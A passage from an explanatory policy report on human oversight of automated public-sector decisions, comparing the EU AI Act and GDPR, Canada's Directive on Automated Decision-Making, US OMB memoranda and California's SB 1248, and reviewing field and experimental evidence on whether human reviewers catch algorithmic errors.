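The argument over contracts matters more to Uber than to the housing office, which has no contract with the courier. The courier has more to fear from another Commission proposal, which could let organisations resist requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. These requests rely on the right of access, which was also the basis for the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the final law includes a broad limit of this kind, a claimant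 preparing an appeal could face a refusal too.

### What the supplier builds and what the office must do

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the "provider", who develops a system, and the "deployer", who uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the housing office is the deployer.

To make effective oversight possible, as Article 14 requires, the provider must build measures into a high-risk system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

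- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop it safely.

For the housing program, this could mean a warning that it is less accurate for self-employed applicants, whose income varies. The caseworker's screen could show the €400 payments that led to the recommendation, beside a button to change it. The EDPS suggests that a welfare program should also recognise cases it cannot handle reliably, such as income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, and pass them to a person. If the supplier had built this in, the courier's file would have reached the caseworker without a recommendation to refuse.

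Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the courier that it uses the system in decisions about him. Because the office is a public body, Article 27 also requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. DLA Piper points out that this assessment must describe how the office will carry out human oversight and handle complaints.

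Neither article sets a minimum time per file or requires a person to approve each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. The office might therefore satisfy the AI Act with a supervisor who watches a stream of automatic refusals and can step in, but it would still breach Article 22 unless a law authorised those refusals. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an office could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions in the sense of the SCHUFA ruling, because the Court looks at the whole process that led to the decision.

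### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching a face in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to a recital, the system's operator can be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks automatically.

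The two-person rule is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring a human in the loop, but it has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the second check where it would do the most good, since police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems and a mistaken match can lead to an arrest.

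The rule would not apply to the housing office even if it used face recognition to confirm that the courier was who he claimed to be, because the AI Act treats such one-to-one verification separately from picking someone out of a crowd.

### Which public uses are high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, most of which Annex III of the AI Act lists by purpose. For public services, the most important entry covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The courier's program is on the list. An AI system that calculated welfare debts would be too, because "reclaim" includes recovering overpayments.

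Annex III also includes:

- systems that prioritise emergency calls or dispatch ambulances;
- systems that decide on school admissions or mark exams;
- certain uses by police, courts, and migration and asylum authorities;
- systems that employers, including public ones, use to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor staff.

The last entry gives public employees some protection when AI makes decisions about them, because employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. But Articles 14 and 26 do not prevent the housing office from dismissing caseworkers because the program now does most of their work.

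A supplier can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work or is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because the supplier assesses its own product and no authority checks the assessment beforehand. A program sold as "support" can still influence the decisions of the person using it. But their criticism is weaker for benefits systems, because the exception never covers a system that profiles individuals. The courier's program evaluates his finances from personal data, which is profiling.

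The Commission has addressed the same weakness in draft guidelines on high-risk classification, on which it consulted until 23 June 2026. According to Bauer's summary, putting a person between the system and the decision does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output in practice. For example, a supplier might claim that caseworkers always decide, when the office's software accepts an override only with a manager's code that managers never give out. Under the draft, the caseworker's presence would not help the supplier avoid high-risk classification. The draft concerns classification, so it does not settle what counts as effective oversight once a system is high-risk, and Commission guidelines do not bind the courts.

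### Who can prevent automation bias

Article 14 is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Psychological research links it to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether reviewers are accountable for their decisions, as well as to screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but it cannot control how many files a housing office gives each caseworker.

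Suppliers may also treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A caseworker would see a message about automation bias every morning, click it away and carry on as before. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a measure that does not change behaviour should not count. They also warn that a cautious supplier could design its program to make staff doubt everything it recommends, which would lead them to overturn correct recommendations too.

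They answer the imbalance by reading Article 26 together with Article 14. If caseworkers need training and support to oversee the system, and Article 14 lists automation bias as something they must be aware of, the office has to prepare them for it as far as it controls the causes. This interpretation is plausible, and "support" could reasonably include enough time, but no court has yet confirmed it. The criticism is therefore strongest when directed at the vagueness of Article 26. The article binds the office but doesn't mention automation bias or caseloads, so an office with a tight budget can easily conclude that a half-day course is enough.

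Laux and Ruschemeier propose filling in the detail through harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. They argue that these standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers responsible. Referring to current research would let the requirements change as the evidence does.

Enforcement would remain difficult. One bad refusal cannot show that a caseworker was biased, because she might have made the same mistake without the program. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, including the time stamps on decisions. If the logs showed that caseworkers typically signed refusals within eight seconds, an expert could assess the process without having to prove what any caseworker was thinking. A provider that breaches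 its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether, and how far, its own public authorities can be fined.

### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives the most concrete account of what an office should do. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and states that it is not a formal compliance tool. Much of it concerns reviewers' working conditions, which Article 26 does not address. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Managers should record and analyse every override, and at least two people should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.

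Other items on the checklist are meant to keep reviewers alert. The organisation should rotate them between tasks, periodically test how they decide without the system, and insert artificial errors to see whether they notice. The EDPS addresses the moral crumple zone by advising the organisation to look for the underlying cause of a failure and avoid scapegoating. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use.

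For an office with 300 claims a week, these measures add to the 100 hours it takes to review every claim properly once. If the program recommends refusing 60 claims, a second independent review of those, at twenty minutes each, takes another 20 hours. Auditing 10% of all decisions, the sampling rate the EDPS gives as an example, adds 10 more. The office then needs 130 hours a week, before training or rest breaks.

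### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests of human oversight. In the empirical tests, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but they show only that an office has procedures, so an office can pass even if its caseworkers miss the program's errors. Experiments give direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require specialists, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

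The housing office could test its caseworkers on 400 old claims whose correct outcome is known, with wrong recommendations attached to 40 of them. Suppose the caseworkers correct 24 of the 40 wrong recommendations (60%) and wrongly change 18 of the 360 sound ones (5%). If the program is also wrong 10% of the time in ordinary use, 30 of the 300 weekly recommendations will be wrong. At the same rates, the caseworkers will correct 18, miss 12 and introduce about 14 new errors. Review would reduce the weekly total only from 30 errors to about 26.

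Whether that is worth 100 hours a week depends on the kind of error. If the caseworkers mostly overturn wrongful refusals, and their own mistakes are mostly approvals that the office can correct later, the review may still be worthwhile. The AI Act sets no threshold for how well oversight must work, and Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Organisations could also justify whatever they had done as the best option available.

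Bauer is more pessimistic and holds that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the office assigned and trained an overseer, and not whether that person could catch an error. Planting known errors weakens this objection because it shows how often reviewers notice them, but this does not work for every kind of error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment program whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and misses the target. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably find the selection fair. EU discrimination law sets no single threshold for deciding whether it is.

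### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council gave its final approval in June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendment came into force on 27 July. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The 2024 version of the Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use.

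Until December 2027, the housing office therefore has no duty under Article 26 to give its caseworkers training, authority and support. It must still comply with the GDPR, including Article 22, the right of access and the duty to assess the impact of risky data processing before it begins. National law on administrative decisions and appeals also applies, and Italy has added its own AI law. The AI Act's bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

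EU institutions follow a separate data protection regulation with rules like those of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces it. The EDPS is also the market surveillance authority for the AI systems these institutions use (*Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, EDPS, 2026).

Liability law is little help to the courier. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier to prove that software was defective. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a benefit they should have received.

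A public body that wants better oversight sooner can require it in the contract when it buys a system. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, give the example of a clause under which staff can override every recommendation and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer would test these functions with representative users before accepting the product. They based the proposal on a review of earlier research and have not yet tried it with a real authority. Such a clause would give the housing office a working override button and a record of how often caseworkers use it, but the office would still have to pay for the twenty minutes per file.

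## Canada and the United States: human involvement scaled to the stakes

An office that cannot spend twenty minutes on every file could focus its reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. Canada's federal government ranks its systems on four levels, and at the upper two a person must make the final decision. US federal agencies use a single threshold, above which extra safeguards apply. In California, a 2026 bill would have made human review depend on whether the agency was about to say yes or no.

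### Which Canadian systems count

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new systems since April 2020. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an officer make one, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign off on the decision, as an office might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of covered systems, including a program that recommends approving or refusing a benefit and one that only summarises a client's file for the officer.

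The directive also covers fixed rules that replace human judgment, but not simple calculations or criteria taken straight from legislation, such as a minimum age. It would probably have covered Robodebt's income averaging. A department could have described this as arithmetic, but the averaging replaced an officer's judgment about whether the evidence proved a debt, and no statute prescribed it.

The directive has large gaps elsewhere. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, and it excludes national security systems. It applies to systems from before April 2020 only after they change significantly. A department can also ask an internal review board to exempt it from particular requirements.

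### Scoring a system

The department finds its system's level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire it completes at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of the points and those about effects on people for 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The system's score as a percentage of 169 determines its level.

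Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks, for example through consultation, audit trails and a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

One published assessment covers a machine-learning model for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. According to the Government of Canada, the model directs officers towards cases that matter most to claimants or to the program, and staff check others at random. Without the random checks, staff might not notice if the model was passing over cases that needed an officer.

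An invented example shows how the scoring would work for a program like this. If the department scores 14 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 24 for the effects and 28 for the data, the total is 88 points, or 52%, which is Level III. If it also earns 62 of the 77 points for managing risk, it deducts 15% from that total. This leaves 74.8 points, or 44%, which is Level II, where no human has to make the final decision.

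The deduction would have the same effect on any project with between 87 and 99 points. This has some logic, because a system with good records and an easy appeal is less dangerous than one without them. But an appeal helps only the people who use it, and the deduction can remove the officer who would have protected everyone else.

Two other features of the scoring can produce a low level. First, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If the department in the example could not answer questions that had contributed four points, its score would fall to 84 points, just under 50%, which is Level II even without a deduction. Second, low scores in other areas can offset severe effects. A system with the maximum score for both its effects and its type of decision would have 60 points from those two areas, only 36% of the total, and would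 need points from other areas to reach Level III.

### What each level requires

The main requirements in the April 2023 version of the directive were as follows.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Final decision | Outside experts consulted | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | System may decide alone | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | System may decide alone | At least one | None |
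| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | Human | At least one | Department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | Human | At least two | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

For the lowest-risk systems, the department publishes a general explanation of common decisions. At higher levels, it must give clients a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit or service. Training requirements rise from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with a check that staff have completed them.

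The recourse requirement is the same at every level. The department must offer clients any existing means of challenging the decision, but the directive does not create a new appeal.

If a Canadian version of the courier's housing program were rated Level II, it could refuse his claim without an officer reading the file. He would have to appeal after the refusal, as he would under a European law that authorised automated refusals. At Level III, the 2023 text required only that a human make the final decision and that there be "specific human intervention points" along the way, which a caseworker clearing thirty files before lunch could satisfy.

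### The 2025 amendments and the evidence on compliance

The Government of Canada tried to close this gap with a draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. At the lower levels, they would take part in quality assurance and could also override decisions. Departments would record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults in the system. Such a duty could have helped in Australia, where successful appeals did not lead the department to change its method.

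The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as more transparency about systems and their effects, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The government also added more detailed questions to the impact assessment.

The Government of Canada's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was meant partly to increase and verify departments' compliance. Under the draft, a senior official would approve a summary of how each system met the requirements and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before the system launched. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of what departments reported. Oddly, the draft also deleted the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance, although the government's general compliance rules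 would presumably still have applied.

Ashley Casovan, who worked on the original directive, told members of parliament that people putting it into practice had earlier wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and nobody had developed one, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A department could therefore know that it needed a human decision at Level III without knowing how thorough the human had to be.

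Departments must publish their assessments on the government's open data portal. Published assessments include those for tools that process privately sponsored refugee applications and for a hiring pilot at the Treasury Board Secretariat. But publication is incomplete. Law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the portal "(and some are)".

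Canada launched its federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that departments use 86% of them internally for efficiency. It also found that the register obscures the discretion and training people need to operate the systems. The paper warns that a register like this can give the appearance of accountability without helping anyone contest a decision.

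Das and colleagues studied the register's entries and did not observe officers at work, so their evidence is about disclosure. The total of 409 also does not show how many impact assessments should exist, because the directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions. Still, an internal tool can affect the public, for example by summarising a refugee's file for the officer who decides the case. The register reveals little about how carefully that officer checks the summary.

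The first version of the register was explicitly basic, and officials assembled it from existing records. The government has promised a second version by the end of 2026 and reported "substantial progress" in June. According to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026), the register is supposed to cover quality assurance and accountability measures.

### Two White House memoranda

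In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10 on federal agencies' use of AI. Nordot reports that the memo singled out uses affecting safety, such as the control of dams and electrical grids, and uses affecting rights, such as decisions about health care, housing, employment and immigration status. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards in place and had to stop using any AI that could not meet them.

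The human's role depended on how the AI was used. In federal health care, a person had to verify AI results that supported a diagnosis. When AI detected fraud in government services, a person had to review the results, and people harmed by the AI could seek a remedy. Michigan's unemployment agency had left out this human review when it let MiDAS detect fraud alone. Air travellers could opt out of facial recognition at Transportation Security Administration screening.

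The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the memorandum but objected to its broad exceptions for national security systems and intelligence agencies. It also pointed out that harmful uses of AI by state governments remained largely unchecked, which matters for benefits because states run programs such as unemployment insurance.

The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which merged the two groups into one category called "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. M-25-21 also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency may conclude in writing that its own version of a listed use does not meet the definition.

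The new memorandum kept much of the earlier protection. Agencies still had to test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They also had to offer people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. But the memorandum dropped the general duties to notify people of adverse AI-assisted decisions and to let them opt out where practicable. Without notice, the chance to appeal is weaker, because a claimant may never learn that a program flagged her.

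Under both memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB, and the agency had to publish a summary. The first reason is sensible, since waiting for a human could be dangerous in an emergency. The second is riskier because a benefits agency with a large backlog could argue that careful review impedes its operations. But the backlog also makes a faulty system more harmful.

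### California's different treatment of yes and no

SB 1248, which Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, applied to benefits, social services and professional licences from state agencies. It allowed an agency to use software to check whether an application met minimum conditions, but not to refuse someone solely because of the software's output unless federal or state law expressly permitted it. A person also had to review any output that pointed towards a refusal before the agency acted on it.

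Cabaldon wanted agencies to automate clear approvals so that caseworkers could concentrate on difficult cases. In the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *State agencies* (2026), he describes families who wait weeks or months for food assistance or health coverage. He also cites figures showing that automation in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, increased successful renewals by 21.6 percentage points and reduced refusals on procedural grounds by 8.3 points. These figures support automating approvals, but they do not measure whether human review catches wrongful refusals.

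If the housing office reviewed only the 60 claims a week that its program recommended refusing, it would need 20 hours instead of 100. It could spend an hour on each of those claims, three times as long as before, and still save 40 hours.

A separate clause of the bill might have prevented this by requiring an employee or another authorised person to verify any output that "may materially affect service levels" before the agency relied on it. Approving a benefit arguably does that, in which case staff would have had to check approvals too. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *State agencies* (2026) asked what would count as adequate verification and whether an agency's own employee could do it. It also noted that the bill included no enforcement scheme and named no agency to oversee compliance.

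Three labour organisations, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, opposed the bill. They wanted public employees to be "in command" of these systems, not merely "in the loop". They argued that other decisions could matter as much as refusals, and that the bill did not define proper human review. They also feared that automation would gradually deskill staff, change their job classifications and displace them. The unions had reason to worry even though the bill required a human for every refusal, because the 80 hours that the housing office could save by not reviewing approvals equal two full-time jobs.

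They were also right that a mistaken approval can do harm. A nurse who should not have a licence can injure patients, who have no part in the application. A mistaken benefit payment can harm the person who receives it, because the agency may later demand the money back after it has been spent on rent. The case for reviewing refusals first is still good for benefits, because a wrongful refusal immediately leaves a person without money, but it is weaker for licences.

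The bill passed two Senate committees but stalled in a third, the Appropriations Committee. On 4 May 2026 it went to the suspense file, where that committee puts bills with significant costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) show that the committee held it there ten days later, but list no reason. At the same hearing the committee passed SB 947, on automated decisions by employers. LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) still showed the hold as the bill's last action in September, after the legislature's deadline for passing bills that session.

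### Who decides how high the stakes are

The EDPS (2026) supports scaling oversight to risk in principle. It recommends more formal and robust oversight, with fail-safes, where a system is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter oversight for less risky uses. This makes sense when staff are scarce, because an officer who must approve hundreds of routine address changes will have less time and attention for a case in which someone could lose their home.

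The trouble is that the agency judging the risk is usually the one that wants to save staff time. In California, a 2023 law required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used or planned to use, and the department relied on the agencies' own reports. Of 204 agencies, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system. Yet ArcaMax reports that Cabaldon, defending SB 1248, named the system that determines eligibility for Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people on low incomes, as an automated decision system already in use.

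The agencies may have reported truthfully. The law's definition covers systems based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that assist or replace *discretionary* decisions, and an agency could reasonably decide that a program applying fixed income limits involves no discretion. But if the definition leaves out a system that helps decide who gets health care, an inventory that lists no systems is a poor measure of the risk to the public.

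Officials can also underestimate harm in good faith. A debt can in principle be reversed, so an official assessing Robodebt in 2015 might have called its effects moderate and short-term. Yet some claimants are still waiting for compensation more than a decade later.

Canada checks self-classification better than California does for its inventory, because Canadian departments must answer set questions and publish the results. At Level II and above, outside experts must also examine the system, and the 2024 draft would have required them to examine the impact assessment itself. That review would catch some errors, but a department that wrongly puts its system at Level I does not have to consult the experts.

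A rule that depends on the outcome, like SB 1248's, is harder to manipulate, because whether an agency is about to refuse a benefit is a matter of fact, while a risk score depends on dozens of judgments. However, the bill defined an automated decision system much as the inventory law did, so an agency that had reported no such systems could have argued that the new duty did not apply to it. Canada's broader definition, which includes rule-based programs, would be a better starting point. An independent auditor could then re-score a random sample of assessments, including those at Level I, and require a human decision wherever the department had set the level too low.

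## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Requiring a human decision improves results only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 350. She also changes 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which creates 190 new errors. The agency now has 540 errors instead of 500, and it has also paid for the review.

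### When review helps

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of correct ones that she changes. Without review, the share of wrong decisions is p. With review it is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f, which adds the errors she missed to the errors she made. This is smaller than p only if

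p × c > (1 − p) × f

In the example, 5% × 30% is 1.5% and 95% × 2% is 1.9%, so review does harm. The condition gets harder to meet as the program improves:

| Share of recommendations wrong | Catch rate must be more than this many times the false-override rate | With a 30% catch rate, false overrides must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 12.9% |
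| 50% | 1 | 30% |

The housing office's caseworkers corrected 60% of the wrong recommendations and changed 5% of the sound ones, which reduced errors slightly when the program was wrong 10% of the time. If the supplier halved that rate, 15 of the 300 weekly recommendations would be wrong, and the caseworkers would correct nine of them but add about 14 new errors. At the other extreme, when Michigan reviewed fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, it reversed 85% of them, so even a reviewer who reversed findings at random would have reduced the errors.

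For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is met exactly when more than half of all overrides are right. In the opening example, only 150 of 340 are, or 44%. An agency can learn very little from the number of overrides alone, but it can run a simple test by re-examining a sample of them, even if it doesn't know how often the program errs.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 150 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 190 new ones were mistaken approvals, the review would still be worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal did at least 1.3 times as much harm as a mistaken approval.

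### Mistaken scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The first version estimated each child's chance of entering foster care and of being reported again, then displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If a foster care score reached 18, the program labelled the case a mandatory investigation, but a screener could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

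The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so screeners had seen some scores that were too low or too high. The fault made it possible to study how people respond to false scores when deciding about real children, which no ethics board would let researchers test deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction to examine how screeners had dealt with the errors.

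Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the program labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing when the program had understated a risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

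Even so, most families with a mistaken mandatory label were still investigated. "Mistaken" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the program should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, and a screener may be right to depart from it. The percentages therefore can't simply serve as the formula's catch rate and false-override rate.

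The screeners had several advantages. They knew what the caller had reported, could open the original records, where the family's history was intact, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Fewer staff will have that earlier experience each year. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions at a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than the decisions of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. New staff may be right to give the score more weight, but they may also never have learned to read a file without it.

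The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019), and later versions predict only removal from the home. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties. Allegheny County DHS's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the program as supporting professional judgment and estimating the chance that a child will experience harm. But the authorities decide whether to remove a child, so removal is an imperfect measure of harm.

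### Unchanged profiles in Poland

Polish employment offices used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, or profiles. Clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than a tenth of the errors, even if every change they made was right.

Heavy caseloads and managers who discouraged overrides explain the clerks' behaviour better than automation bias does, because the clerks had a low opinion of the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

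The interview also gave clerks little information. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, its questions sounded open but allowed only fixed answers. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The program put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which offered the least help. AlgorithmWatch notes that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely than others to be put in the third.

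Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that an act of parliament should have specified what data the program could use. The Tribunal ruled on 6 June 2018 and afterwards alerted parliament and the responsible minister to gaps in the procedure for assigning profiles.

The government abolished profiling in June 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that profiling had become routine and that the law offered only symbolic support to people furthest from the labour market. More overrides would not have fixed the lack of support, because even a person in the right profile could get very little help.

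### Risk scores in two Colorado counties

The strongest field evidence that people and a program can work well together comes from a randomised trial in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. In a random subset of the trial's 4,681 cases, the team could look up the program's score for the child's risk of entering foster care. The teams chose to use the score in at least 73% of those cases.

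Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Instead, they shifted their attention towards children who were more likely to come to harm. Their discussion notes suggest that, because the score already summarised the family's history, the teams spent less effort looking it up and more on what had recently changed at home.

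Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. Two people who helped create the Allegheny tool lead the research programme that includes this study, and one of them also developed the tool being studied. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance and used hospital records from outside the agency.

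More importantly, the trial compared teams with and without a score, so it shows that the program helped the teams. It did not test what oversight laws assume, which is that people improve on the program. Testing that directly would have meant letting the program choose families alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the program would have done by itself, and they conclude that the teams with the score probably did better, both in preventing harm and in treating groups fairly. This estimate is good evidence, but weaker than the trial's direct comparison.

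In Douglas, another Colorado county, a similar program had hardly any effect on decisions. The county filmed its teams soon after introducing the tool, as part of a separate randomised trial. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. It found only two cases where a high score led workers to change their decision.

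The workers did not object in principle to the tool. They paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores that contradicted their own view. They usually argued that the tool relied too much on a family's past and had no information about its present situation. They may often have been right, since only 35% of children with the top score of 20 entered foster care within two years. But a worker who accepts a score only when it agrees with her gets no help from it.

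### What experiments have found

Reviewers can go wrong in two opposite ways. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program after seeing it make mistakes, raises the false-override rate. Research up to about 2021 found plenty of both, as Ben Green of the University of Michigan shows in a widely cited review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concludes that people are generally bad at judging when to depart from a program's advice.

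Several of the findings he collects cast doubt on popular remedies. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Explanations sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, however, often overrode recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants before trial, and in some places they did so more often for Black defendants than for white ones with the same score. The programs in these studies were much simpler than today's AI, but the people using them were not very different from today's users.

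*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When advice contradicted other information in front of them, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human.

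The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest they were wary because a scandal had just revealed that Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The finding about automation bias is also narrower than it sounds, because a caseworker who believes a mistaken program only as readily as a mistaken colleague still misses the error.

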